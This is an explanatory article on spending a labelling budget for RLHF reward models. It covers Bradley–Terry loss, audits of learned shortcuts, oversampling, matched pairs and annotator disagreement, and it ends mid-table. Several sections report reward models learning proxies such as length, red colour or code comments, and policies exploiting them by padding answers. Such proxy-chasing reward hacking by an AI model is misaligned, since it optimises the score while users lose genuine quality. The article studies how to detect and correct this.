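# Choosing which preference pairs to label for a reward model: coverage against label precision

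## Preference pairs, reward models and the labelling budget

A reward model gives each of an AI system's responses a single score, higher for better responses. Developers train it on preference pairs, each consisting of one prompt and two responses, with a label recording which response somebody judged better. The trained model can score far more responses than people could read, and developers use its scores to train or steer the language model that writes the responses, called the policy. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

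Comparisons have a practical advantage over grades. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, describes a rater who cannot tell whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but can easily pick the better of two. But comparisons also cost money, and any dataset covers only a small fraction of the prompts and responses that a reward model will have to score. Extending a dataset on a fixed budget therefore means choosing between labelling more kinds of comparison and making each label more reliable.

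### One pair, from prompt to score

In *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, Lambert gives two responses to a prompt asking for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. One opens "Golden swimmer, circling slow" and follows the rule. The other opens "In circles bright, the goldfish glides" and breaks it. Lambert got the second poem by giving the same model the prompt without the rule, which is an easy way to make a pair whose right answer is already known.

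Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, describe one careful way to have human annotators label pairs. Their dataset, released by Nvidia, holds 40,476 pairs. Three to five annotators independently rate each pair on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better) and justify the rating in a sentence or two. Wang and colleagues keep the three ratings that agree most. If those three span more than two points, they discard the pair; otherwise they average the ratings and round the result. For example, ratings of −1, −2 and −3 give −2, a clear preference for the first response. Pairs that come out at 0 stay in the released data, but Wang and colleagues do not train reward models on them.

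According to the RLHF Book, the textbook that includes Lambert's chapter, developers most commonly keep only the direction of the preference and discard the rest of this information. They label one response "chosen" and the other "rejected".

The reward model is usually a language model with a small added layer that turns its internal representation of the prompt and response into one number. If it scores the first poem 1.4 and the second 0.4, the predicted margin is the difference, 1.0. The true margin is the corresponding difference under the preferences the model is supposed to learn, and nobody observes it directly.

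What developers do observe is labels, and they need an assumption to get from labels to margins. Nearly all of them use the Bradley–Terry model, under which the probability of preferring one response is the logistic function of the difference between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores and m is the margin. Equal scores give a probability of one half. Training then adjusts the reward model to make the recorded labels as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing, on average over the dataset, the loss

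loss = −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

For three predicted margins in favour of response A, the formulas give:

| Predicted margin for A | Probability of preferring A | Loss if the label favours A | Loss if the label favours B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 3.05 |

At a margin of 0.2, the model considers the two responses almost equally likely to be preferred, and the loss is similar whichever way the label falls. At a margin of 3, a label that agrees with the model adds almost no loss, while a contrary label adds about sixty times as much. During training, a pair pushes the margin up or down with a strength equal to one minus the probability the model gave to the recorded label. At margin 3, a confirming label therefore pushes with a strength of 0.05, and a contrary label pushes with 0.95, nearly the maximum, even if the annotator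 chose it by accident.

Yes-or-no labels can still indicate the size of a preference if there are enough of them. If 55 out of 100 annotators prefer A, the average loss is lowest at a margin of ln(55/45), or about 0.2. If 95 prefer A, it is lowest at about 2.9.

Annotators can disagree about a pair even when response A has the higher true score. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions that leads to the Bradley–Terry formula. Each response has a fixed true value, but each annotator judges it with a personal bias and picks the response that looks better. If the difference between an annotator's biases on the two responses follows a logistic distribution, the Bradley–Terry probabilities result. Real annotators may not fit these assumptions. Zhao treats the model as a local approximation, since labels also reflect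 fatigue, the wording of the instructions, expertise and disagreement about values.

### Only differences in score are learned

Adding 100 to both poems' scores changes nothing in the formulas, because the margin is still 1.0. The same holds if the constant differs from prompt to prompt. So a poem that scores 1.4 is not necessarily better than an answer about income tax that scores 0.9. Pairs that share a prompt determine the gap between two poems, or between two tax answers, but not the overall level of either group's scores. Zhao concludes that developers should judge a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, its calibration and the behaviour that results from using it, and should not read the raw score as an absolute measure of quality.

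This is harmless in the ordinary uses of the score, which also depend only on differences. The simplest use, drawing several responses from the policy and keeping the one with the highest score, depends only on how the responses rank.

Training the policy on the scores is more sensitive. Developers usually push the policy towards a higher average score, minus a penalty for drifting away from a reference policy, normally the model this stage of training started from. Zhao proves that the ideal policy multiplies the reference policy's probability for each response by e^(score/β), where β sets the weight of the penalty, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. The rescaling cancels any constant added to every score for a prompt, but it preserves the effect of the margins between scores. With β at 0.5, a predicted margin of 1 multiplies the odds of the first poem against the second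 by about 7, and a margin of 3 multiplies them by about 400. If the reward model gets the sign of the margin wrong, the odds move just as far in the wrong direction.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It uses the same loss but replaces the reward model's score with β times the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability of the response to the reference policy's. Findings about data for DPO do not necessarily apply to reward models. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that the two kinds of score generalize differently even after training on the same pairs. DPO's score depended more on the particular words of a response and often did worse on paraphrased or translated responses, but it did about as well or better on new domains such as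 mathematics and code.

### Coverage, label precision and ambiguous comparisons

The Bradley–Terry model comes from settings with many comparisons per competitor. Sun and colleagues cite a public arena in which 130 chatbots met in more than 1.7 million comparisons, over 26,000 per chatbot. That is enough data to estimate each chatbot's score separately. In a preference dataset, a response typically appears in only one comparison, so the reward model has to estimate its score from what it has in common with other responses. The same is true of every response that no annotator saw.

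Coverage is how well the labelled pairs represent the prompts, responses and differences that the reward model will have to judge. Someone who has watched a friend choose between pizzerias a hundred times can predict the next choice of pizzeria, but still has little idea which of two hotels the friend would book. The differences within pairs matter as much as the subjects of the prompts. Zhao points out that if every rejected response is obviously bad, the reward model may learn coarse preferences about format or refusal and miss subtle differences in truthfulness. Even a large dataset can have poor coverage, which also depends on how often the dataset compares each pair of responses (the comparison distribution) and how well those comparisons determine the score differences that matter later (connectivity).

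The responses a reward model must score also change during training, as the policy starts to write answers unlike the ones annotators compared. In Zhao's example, annotators prefer detailed answers because the short ones leave out important qualifications, the reward model learns to treat length as a sign of quality, and the policy then pads its answers. Lambert reports that developers therefore prefer to collect pairs from the model they are training or a closely related one.

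Label precision is how reliably a label records the preference it is meant to capture. Suppose a restaurant asks its guests which of two soups is better seasoned, and every guest is in a hurry and ticks the warmer one. The guests agree perfectly, but their labels are imprecise because they chose by temperature rather than seasoning. Similarly, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a labeller judging written answers may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. Collecting more labels from the same sort of labeller will average out slips of attention, but not an error that all the labellers share. Correcting a shared error requires clearer instructions, more time per pair or people who can check the answer.

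Annotators can disagree without any of them being wrong. An ambiguous comparison is one where careful annotators, or one annotator asked twice, often give different answers. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert shows two poems about an optimistic goldfish, from two leading chatbots of early 2025, and asks which is better. In the earlier pair, a vote for the poem that broke the rule about the letter g would have been a mistake, but no such rule settles this comparison. Readers may want different things from a poem, or may find the two equally good, and a single label records one reader's answer but not the disagreement.

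The usual statistics, such as agreement rates, don't distinguish annotators' mistakes from ambiguous comparisons, although the two call for different purchases. In *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026), two of the paper's authors judged the same 50 comparisons for each of two tasks. They agreed on 80% of the comparisons for helpfulness and 60% for summaries, where coin-tossing would give 50%. These figures are rough because the samples are small. If every comparison had a right answer and both annotators erred independently at the same rate, 80% agreement would mean that each got about 11% of the labels wrong, and 60% would mean about 28%. But the disagreement could equally come from a minority of ambiguous pairs, with nearly all the other labels correct.

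### What a fixed sum can buy

Prices for human labels vary widely. For the reward models in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), annotators spent between 10 seconds and 5 minutes on each pair, at an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. Banerjee and colleagues use a figure of $1.30 per sample, based on a 2022 labelling effort that cost at least $60,000 for at most about 45,000 samples. Their figure covers only annotators' pay. Lambert puts a smaller vendor contract at about $500,000, with data delivered in weekly batches, and expects buyers to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones.

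Whatever the price, a fixed sum has four main uses:

- New prompts, which take the dataset into subjects or kinds of request that it lacks.
- New pairs of responses to prompts that it already has.
- Repeated labels on the same pair.
- More expert annotators. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues required relevant degrees for science prompts, work experience in software engineering for code, and fluency for prompts in other languages.

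Preference pairs from a single prompt are worth much less than the same number of pairs from different prompts, even if they cost less to produce. The RLHF Book describes how annotators for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. Ranking nine responses yields 36 pairs, which are highly correlated because they share a prompt. When the InstructGPT team shuffled such pairs into the dataset as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted.

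Leaving aside the cost of prompts and responses, the constraint is simple:

number of pairs × labels per pair × price per label ≤ budget

At $1.30 a label, $13,000 buys 10,000 labels, enough to label 10,000 pairs once, 3,333 pairs three times or 2,000 pairs five times. Experts who charge five times as much could label 2,000 pairs once for the same money. Wang and colleagues chose to label each pair repeatedly. They paid for at least three labels on each of 40,476 pairs, or more than 120,000 labels, which would have been enough to label three times as many pairs once.

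Repeat labels on existing pairs and labels on new pairs cannot replace each other. A fifth label on the goldfish poems does not help the reward model judge answers about tax law, and a new question about tax law does little good if the annotator cannot tell which answer is correct. In an experiment reported in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, adding 12 million uncurated pairs to a small seed set brought almost no improvement, while adding curated pairs improved the reward model steadily. This is a good reason not to judge a dataset by its size, but it does not show whether the uncurated pairs failed because their labels were unreliable or because they repeated comparisons that the model could already rank.

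The price of a label also depends on whether a person or a language model supplies it. Banerjee and colleagues generated conversations with one language model and had another choose the better response, for between one and two cents a pair. At every budget where they tested both, this data did at least as well as human data. However, they trained with DPO and used a language model to judge the results, so their prices are a more reliable guide to budgeting for a reward model than their comparison of the two sources.

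## Finding out which pairs and features the reward model has learned

Before paying for new labels, a developer can find out what the current reward model has learned from the old ones. Accuracy on held-out pairs is a poor guide to this, because if annotators usually preferred the longer answer, a model that measures only length will rank most of those pairs correctly. A better audit takes one extra training run on the existing pairs, plus some counting and reading.

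### Mapping the pairs

For the training run, developers can borrow a method from text classification. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, recorded how a model's prediction for each training example changed as training went on. For preference pairs, the steps are:

1. Train a reward model on the existing pairs for several epochs, an epoch being one pass through the dataset.
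2. After each epoch, record the probability that the model gives to each pair's recorded label, which is σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).
3. Average each pair's probabilities over the epochs. Swayamdipta and colleagues call this average the confidence.
4. Take the standard deviation of the same probabilities, which they call the variability.
5. Plot all the pairs by these two numbers and read a sample from each region of the plot.

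Four invented pairs show the patterns to look for:

| Pair | Probability of the recorded label after epochs 1 to 5 | Confidence | Variability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70, 0.85, 0.92, 0.95, 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.35, 0.70, 0.40, 0.80, 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.17 |
| C | 0.30, 0.18, 0.12, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| D | 0.52, 0.49, 0.51, 0.48, 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.02 |

Pair A is easy, and pair C is hard because the model settles on the opposite of the label. The predictions for pair B swing. Swayamdipta and colleagues call such examples ambiguous, meaning ambiguous to the model. People may agree perfectly about pair B, so "unstable" is a safer word. The prediction for pair D has stayed close to one half, which suggests that the model has learned nothing from it.

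In the classification datasets that Swayamdipta and colleagues mapped, hard examples were often mislabelled. In preference data, a hard pair can also be a correctly labelled exception to a rule the model has learned. The plot doesn't show which hard pairs are errors and which are exceptions, so the last step is to read them.

Swayamdipta and colleagues also tested what each region contributes. They trained a language model on different thirds of WinoGrande, a set of common-sense puzzles, and tested it on WinoGrande's own validation questions and on a separately collected set of puzzles:

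| Training data | WinoGrande validation | Separate puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| All examples | 79.7% | 86.0% |
| Random third | 73.3% | 85.6% |
| Third with the highest confidence | 69.4% | 83.9% |
| Third with the highest variability | 78.7% | 87.6% |

Training on the easiest third of the examples worked less well than training on a random third, and training on the most unstable third worked slightly better than using the whole dataset when tested on the separate puzzles. But training failed completely on less than the most unstable quarter, until Swayamdipta and colleagues replaced some of those examples with easy ones. These results don't justify a rule for buying preference labels, because each puzzle has a right answer, whereas a preference pair may be unstable because its label was nearly random.

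The method needs some adjustments for reward models because developers often train them for only one or two epochs, which is too few to calculate a meaningful standard deviation. Developers can run extra epochs just for the audit, or save the model several times within an epoch. Extra epochs let the model memorize individual labels, so a rising probability may not reflect anything the model could apply to a new pair. To avoid this, a developer can split the pairs into five parts and map each part with a model trained on the other four, which takes five training runs. The position of a single pair is still approximate. When Swayamdipta and colleagues repeated the WinoGrande run with different random seeds, the correlations between runs averaged 0.75 or more, which is high enough to compare groups of pairs but not to judge a single pair.

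Some newer reward models write out a judgement instead of returning a score, and these can be tested more quickly. *RightDiff* (2026) describes having such a model judge each pair eight times and setting aside 5,000 pairs that it got right between two and six times. This test finds the pairs that a trained model judges inconsistently, but doesn't show how the model came to do so.

### When confident predictions follow length

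A map of pairs doesn't show which feature the easy pairs share. The best-known attempt to find such a feature is *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023), which identified length. The study trained reward models with 7 billion parameters on three datasets. WebGPT has human judgements of long answers to questions. Stack has technical questions, with preferences taken from users' upvotes. RLCD has conversations in which a language model wrote one response under a prompt designed to make it worse.

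| Dataset | Accuracy of always picking the longer response | Accuracy of the reward model | Correlation between score and length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 |
| Stack | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 |

The last column compares eight responses to the same prompt. On WebGPT, annotators preferred the longer response only slightly more often than chance, but the reward model's scores correlated strongly with length.

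To find out why, Singhal and colleagues mapped the training pairs over five epochs, leaving out the first because it was noisy. They used the average predicted margin in favour of the recorded label, where Swayamdipta and colleagues had used its probability. Most pairs had a margin near zero, like pair D in the table of invented pairs. Singhal and colleagues then grouped the pairs by margin and found that the share in which the preferred response was the longer one rose steadily with the margin. The preferred response was usually the longer one in pairs the model got confidently right, and the shorter one in pairs it got confidently wrong. The model had applied the same rule to both groups, favouring the longer response. Someone who read only the confident mistakes, without comparing them with the confident successes, might have blamed the annotators.

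The reward model's bias towards length carried over to the policy. On WebGPT, Singhal and colleagues attributed 98% of the policy's gain in reward to longer answers. They then replaced the reward model with a reward for length alone, up to a target. The resulting policy beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for the policy trained on the reward model. Language models judged these comparisons and may also have favoured long answers.

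Reward models don't always favour longer responses. When Singhal and colleagues trained one on judgements of harmlessness, its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length, presumably because a short refusal is often harmless. An audit therefore has to start from a list of features the model might have learned, such as length, bulleted lists, refusals, flattery, citations and comments in code. For each feature, the developer can compare how often the labels favour the response with more of it with how often the model does. If the labels favour the response with more bullet points 55% of the time and the model does so 80% of the time, the model is probably using bullet points as a proxy for something else. Repeating the count at different margins, as Singhal and colleagues did, shows whether the model's most confident predictions depend on the feature.

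A search found no repeat of the length analysis on reward models from 2025 or 2026, so the 2023 figures may not describe current models. Singhal and colleagues tried a model with 13 billion parameters and found only a marginal gain in accuracy. More recent work shows that preference datasets still contain shortcuts. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), an audit of open preference datasets, found that many pairs in Code-Preference-Pairs contain two programs that differ only in whether they have inline comments. A reward model could learn to score the comments and ignore the code. *RightDiff* describes the same dataset as pairs of correct and deliberately broken programs, with comments that revealed the errors removed so that style would not show which program was correct. The two descriptions may refer to different versions of the dataset, but if they refer to the same one, removing the error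 comments left another shortcut in place.

### Why common features win

A weak preference that shows up in nearly every pair can crowd out a strong preference that shows up in a few. Im and Li (2024) give part of the explanation in *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback*, a study of DPO. They trained a language model to say yes to statements that fit a persona, such as agreeableness, and no to statements that don't. For each persona, they took the model's average internal representation of the statements it should accept and subtracted the average for those it should reject. This gave one vector per persona, labelled b₁, b₂ and so on. The longer the vector, the more easily the model can tell the two sets of statements apart before training.

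Im and Li proved that the first DPO update on a mixture of m behaviours points along the average of their vectors:

b̄ = (b₁ + b₂ + … + bₘ) / m

This update improves behaviour i in proportion to the dot product b̄ · bᵢ. If b₁ is (3, 0) and b₂ is (0, 1), their average b̄ is (1.5, 0.5). The dot products are then 4.5 and 0.5, so the first behaviour improves nine times as fast as the second. If b₂ is instead (−1, 1), the two behaviours partly conflict. The dot products become 3 and −0.5, so the first update makes the second behaviour worse.

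The prediction held when they trained on pairs of behaviours together. The loss fell faster for the behaviour that the formula favoured, and the gap was wider where the formula predicted a wider one. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) reports a related result for ordinary responses. It splits UltraFeedback, a dataset with ratings by a language model, into three parts by the difference between the ratings of the two responses in each pair. Training on the pairs with large differences reduced the loss faster and produced larger margins than training on the pairs with small ones.

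Im and Li gave every behaviour equal weight, but the first update is an average over the dataset, so a kind of pair that makes up 2% of the dataset contributes 2% of that update. The same reasoning applies to a reward model, whose loss has the same form.

Suppose a reward model has only two adjustable weights, one for being the longer response and one for containing a fabricated citation. In 98% of the pairs neither response has a fabricated citation, and the longer one wins 65% of the time. In the other 2% the longer response contains a fabricated citation and wins only 5% of the time. Both weights start at zero, so the model initially gives every response a probability of one half. Each pair then pulls on a weight in proportion to the gap between the label and that probability. The average pulls are:

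length: 0.98 × (0.65 − 0.50) + 0.02 × (0.05 − 0.50) = 0.138

citation: 0.02 × (0.05 − 0.50) = −0.009

Annotators care much more about the citation, which moves their choice 45 percentage points away from an even split, than about length, which moves it 15. Yet the pull on the length weight is about fifteen times as strong as the pull on the citation weight.

A model that uses only length gives the longer response a 64% probability of being preferred in both groups, although the correct figure for responses with fabricated citations is 5%. Because it always favors the longer response, it agrees with 63.8% of the labels, while a model that had learned both preferences exactly would agree with 65.6%. A developer watching overall accuracy could easily miss a gap of less than two points.

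If a model is given both features, its weights eventually reach 0.62 for length and −3.56 for a fabricated citation, which reproduce the 65% and 5% preference rates. But after twenty steps of gradient descent with a step size of 1, the length weight has moved 92% of the way to its final value and the citation weight only 6%. If the developer stops training there, the model still predicts a 59% chance that the response with the fabricated citation is preferred.

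On a map of this dataset, most of the citation pairs would fall in the low-confidence region, because the length-only model gives their labels a probability of only 36%. The 35% of pairs in the common group where the shorter response won would fall there too. Someone who read a hundred low-confidence pairs would therefore find about five with fabricated citations, which is enough to notice a pattern, compared with two in a random sample of a hundred. A filter that removed hard pairs before anyone read them would remove nearly all the evidence about citations.

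Groups this small occur in real data. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) lists the sources of a training pool of about 796,000 pairs. PKU-SafeRLHF, the only source it describes as providing safety comparisons, supplies 27,000 of them, or about 3%. A feature that mattered only in those pairs would start at about the same disadvantage as the fabricated citation.

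### Whether more pairs of the same kind help

Doubling the example dataset without changing its mixture leaves both pulls unchanged. It may still help somewhat, because it provides twice as many citation pairs, and more training steps if the model goes through all of them. Experiments with simulated robots, where the researchers know the true reward, give an idea of how much extra data helps.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, generated labels from a known reward, trained reward models on 780, 7,140 and 52,326 pairs, and then trained robots on the learned scores. By causal confusion they mean that a reward model relies on features that go along with the preferred behaviour without being what makes it preferable. These were the results for three tasks:

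| Task | Test accuracy of the reward model, smallest to largest dataset | Success of the robot, smallest to largest dataset | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 94%, 96%, 97% | 4%, 5%, 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 89%, 96%, 98% | 6%, 44%, 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 87%, 92%, 93% | 0%, 0.3%, 1% | 97% |

The feeding robot did much better with more data but still failed in two attempts out of five. In nearly all of its training examples, the spoon approached the patient's mouth from the front. The reward model learned to reward movement in that direction rather than closeness to the mouth, so it scored the spoon even higher when it continued past the mouth and behind the head. The problem didn't show up in test accuracy because the test pairs came from the same kind of examples. All the pairs in the largest dataset came from comparing each of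 324 recordings with every other, so the number of pairs overstates the dataset's variety.

HalfCheetah, a running task, was an exception. The reward model trained on 780 pairs preferred a bad policy to a good one, but the models trained on larger datasets roughly agreed with the true reward. Tien and colleagues attributed this to simplicity, since the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed.

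Tien and colleagues also tried collecting pairs from the robot as it learned, which should expose a mistake like the spoon behind the head. Over fifty rounds, they added comparisons involving ten new recordings and continued training. Test error stayed very low, but the robot still performed badly. They call this a preliminary exploration, so it is weak evidence against collecting fresh pairs in general, but it suggests that fresh pairs are not guaranteed to correct such mistakes.

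In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) had simulated robot arms handle one of two cubes. The preferred behaviour was always to handle the larger one. In the training pairs for the picking task, the larger cube was always red, and at test time the researchers swapped the colours. An ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model scored 98% before the swap and 54% after it. With camera images as input, its score fell from 83% to 17%, so it was mostly choosing the red cube whatever its size.

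Hwang and colleagues trained a single model on two tasks, picking and placing, with the colours reversed in the placing task. With 200, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 pairs per task, accuracy on the picking task after the swap was 57%, 63%, 60% and 69%. When the total was held at 4,000 pairs, the ordinary model scored 69% on picking and 77% on placing with data from two tasks, and 71% and 84% with data from four. The four-task data did slightly better, but the figures are averages over only three runs, and neither dataset fixed the problem.

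Theory suggests that a reward model may need fewer pairs if only a few features matter. In *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, Yao, He and Gastpar (2025) considered a reward that is a weighted sum of d known features, of which only k have any effect. The best achievable error shrinks in proportion to d/n, where n is the number of pairs, if the learning method ignores this sparsity, and in proportion to k log(d/k)/n if it uses it. For 4,096 features of which 20 matter, the second expression is about 38 times smaller, ignoring constants. But Yao and colleagues measure the error on the same comparisons that the model trained on. If the larger cube is red in every comparison, a model that treats colour instead of size as the only important feature has no error by this measure.

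### Making a rare difference count

If labeling more pairs from the same mixture would help too little to justify the cost, the developer has to change the mixture or collect a different kind of answer. To compare these options in the citation example, suppose the dataset has 10,000 pairs, 200 of which contain a fabricated citation, and the developer can afford to label 2,250 more. At $1.30 each, the new labels would cost $2,925, not counting the work of producing the responses.

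| Extra pairs | Pull towards longer responses | Pull against fabricated citations |
|---|---|---|
| Same mixture as before | 0.138 | 0.009 |
| Longer response has a fabricated citation | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Equal length, one response has a fabricated citation | 0.113 | 0.094 |

The middle row shows oversampling, which raises the citation group to 20% of the dataset. At the start of training, the citation weight now changes three times as fast as the length weight. The final weights stay the same for a model that uses both features, because annotators' preferences within each group haven't changed. A model that uses only length would do worse on ordinary pairs, since it would now give the longer response a 53% chance of being preferred in every pair.

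The developer could get the same pulls without any new labels by counting each of the existing 200 citation pairs about twelve times. This is worth trying first, but it adds no new information. The response with the fabricated citation won in about ten of the 200 pairs, perhaps because the annotator didn't check it, and those labels would also count twelve times. The model would still have seen only 200 fabricated citations, and might learn to recognize those particular ones.

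The bottom row uses matched pairs, in which the two responses have the same length and differ in the citation. Length can't explain any of these labels, so the pairs teach the model about citations without temporarily suppressing what it learns about length. The figures depend on the Bradley–Terry model holding, in which case the response with the fabricated citation would win about 3% of the time. Matched pairs seem the best use of the money for a shortcut that the audit has already identified. However, somebody has to write them, and every edit risks creating a new shortcut, as the inline comments in Code-Preference-Pairs illustrate. Zhao also warns that labels can become noisy and expensive when the responses are too similar.

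Balancing the whole dataset takes less work than matching each pair, but the results are less reliable. Singhal and colleagues deleted pairs until the longer response won as often as the shorter one at each difference in length. On Stack this worked well. The correlation between score and length fell from 0.55 to −0.09, and the resulting policy wrote much shorter answers that beat the standard policy's in 57% of comparisons. On WebGPT the reward model's accuracy fell to 53%, barely above chance. On RLCD the correlation with length fell only from 0.67 to 0.62, even though the labels no longer favoured length overall. Deleting pairs also made the datasets smaller, which may account for part of the lost accuracy.

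Another of their methods needs no annotators. They labelled the rejected response to a prompt as preferred over a good response to an unrelated prompt, which teaches the model that relevance matters. Enlarging the original data by a quarter with these pairs cut the correlation on WebGPT from 0.72 to 0.35 with no loss of accuracy. The effect on policies was mixed, with a clear improvement on Stack and a clear decline on RLCD.

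Oversampling and matching both require the developer to know which feature is being neglected. Annotators often know, but a yes-or-no label doesn't record it. Hwang and colleagues asked whether attaching a short reason to each label, such as "the cube is larger", could correct the model that had learned colour. Their method turns the reason into a direction in the model's internal space, then splits the representation of each behaviour into a part along that direction and a part at right angles to it. Training makes the first part account for the preference and pushes the second part toward giving both behaviours equal scores.

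With 1,000 pairs per task, this raised accuracy on the picking task after the colour swap from 60% to 82%, and with 2,000 pairs it reached 91%. Training the model to predict the reason as well as the preference gave only 62% with 1,000 pairs, so the training evidently also had to stop other features from explaining the label. Attaching reasons to only a quarter of the pairs still gave 78%. If writing a reason doubles the price of a label, this would raise the total labelling cost by 25%.

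A program generated these reasons, and they were always correct. People may give the reason that is easiest to put into words, and Hwang and colleagues note that reasons from people may be noisy or costly. They also tested only simulated robots. For text, the annotators' comments in HelpSteer3-Preference already provide some of the raw material. Even without a special training method, a developer could count how often such comments mention accuracy, tone or length, and compare the counts with the features that affect the reward model's scores.

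In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) ask people more directly which features matter. In their example, people choosing between two mushrooms say which one they prefer overall, which one they prefer on each feature, and which features mattered. The researchers treat any feature the person leaves out as irrelevant, so they can swap its values between the two mushrooms, keep the label and add the result as a new pair. With three unmentioned features, a single answer yields seven new pairs. In their user study, the extra questions did not significantly increase people's effort.

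In the citation example, this method would use one annotator's remark that a source doesn't exist to create a pair the dataset lacks, in which the shorter response has the fabricated citation. But Peng and colleagues worked with rewards that are simple sums over a known list of features, where it is easy to swap two values. Real responses are harder to edit this way, because shortening an essay changes more than its length. An annotator's failure to mention a feature is also weak evidence that it didn't matter, since someone who objects to a fabricated citation may have cared about length too. It would be safer to ask about the suspected feature directly, starting with pairs that the reward model got confidently wrong, where an annotator's reason can show whether the label or the model is wrong.

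## What an ambiguous comparison costs and what it can teach

Matched pairs can correct a shortcut because the two responses differ in little besides the feature in question, but for the same reason people may find them hard to judge. Whether a hard pair is worth its price depends on why it is hard. Apart from mistakes, annotators give different answers for three main reasons:

- The responses are nearly the same. Two goldfish poems that differ in a single adjective leave an annotator little to choose between.
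- Their merits conflict. One answer about a medicine lists every side effect, and the other is short enough for a worried parent to finish. The same annotator may pick one on Monday and the other on Thursday.
- Annotators want different things. One likes numbered lists and another likes paragraphs, and each would answer the same way every time.

Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, call the first state indifference and the second conflict. In their trolley problem examples, someone must choose what a runaway trolley will spare. Most people would be indifferent between an old sandwich and a plastic bag, but conflicted between their mother and a thousand other people. The Bradley–Terry model can give both choices a margin of zero, so it doesn't distinguish indifference from conflict.

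A developer can separate the three causes with a few extra questions. If annotators disagree with each other but repeat their own answers, they probably want different things. If they reverse their own answers, it helps to ask how similar the two responses are, which people seem able to judge. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of response pairs, then rated some pairs again after a delay and in reverse order. They repeated their exact rating of overall similarity in 16 of 24 cases and of similarity in meaning in 19 of 24. When the two responses were identical, they gave the top score in 46 of 48 judgments.

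Mistakes call for a different remedy. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) treats disagreement as noise when it comes from inattention or unclear guidelines, which a developer can fix, and as signal when it comes from annotators' own beliefs and experience. Disagreement caused by conflicting merits doesn't fit neatly into either group, because an annotator who changes her mind about the medicine hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

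The best available count of causes comes from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*. They read samples of pairs on which annotators had disagreed, from two datasets called MultiPref and HelpSteer2. These were some of the reasons they found:

| Reason for disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
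| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Several reasons could apply to the same pair, and the readers agreed only moderately on which ones did. The list doesn't include near-identical responses, partly because the researchers had excluded pairs on which every annotator reported a tie or only a slight preference.

### How often people disagree, with others and with themselves

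By that definition, annotators disagreed on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. Some annotators strongly preferred one response while others strongly preferred the other in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs. Near-identical responses probably do not explain many of these strong disagreements.

Researchers often summarize agreement between annotators with weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements most. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Zhang, Wang and colleagues calculated 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, using every annotation. Wang and colleagues report 0.890 for HelpSteer3-Preference. They credit strict recruitment and quality control, and also their filter, which discards pairs whose closest three ratings span more than two points.

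A filter like this can produce a high kappa by itself. Suppose three annotators rated every pair at random on the same six-point scale. The two-point rule would discard 72% of the pairs, and the rest would have a kappa of about 0.8. HelpSteer3's annotators were surely not guessing, but its kappa of 0.890 covers only the pairs that were kept, so it is little guide to how common ambiguous comparisons are. Human review can also raise agreement. According to *HelpSteer2* (2024), kappa for ratings of helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after at least two people had reviewed each annotation. Some of that gain probably came from corrected errors, and some may have come from annotators adopting the reviewers' tastes.

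The preference strength that annotators report is no easier to interpret. In HelpSteer3's general, science and code subsets, ratings cluster around "better" for one response or the other, while in the multilingual subset they cluster around zero. A different company supplied the multilingual annotators, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the company used for the other subsets may have trained its annotators to give stronger judgments. They also suggest that easier prompts may explain the difference.

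Simple agreement rates are easier to interpret. *TaP* (2025) reports nearly 80% agreement between people who judged responses to 300 prompts and could answer "tie". *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested how often people disagree with themselves. Ten people compared pairs of responses to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Three days later, they repeated the judgments without seeing their earlier answers.

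| First answer | Same response preferred three days later | Rate |
|---|---|---|
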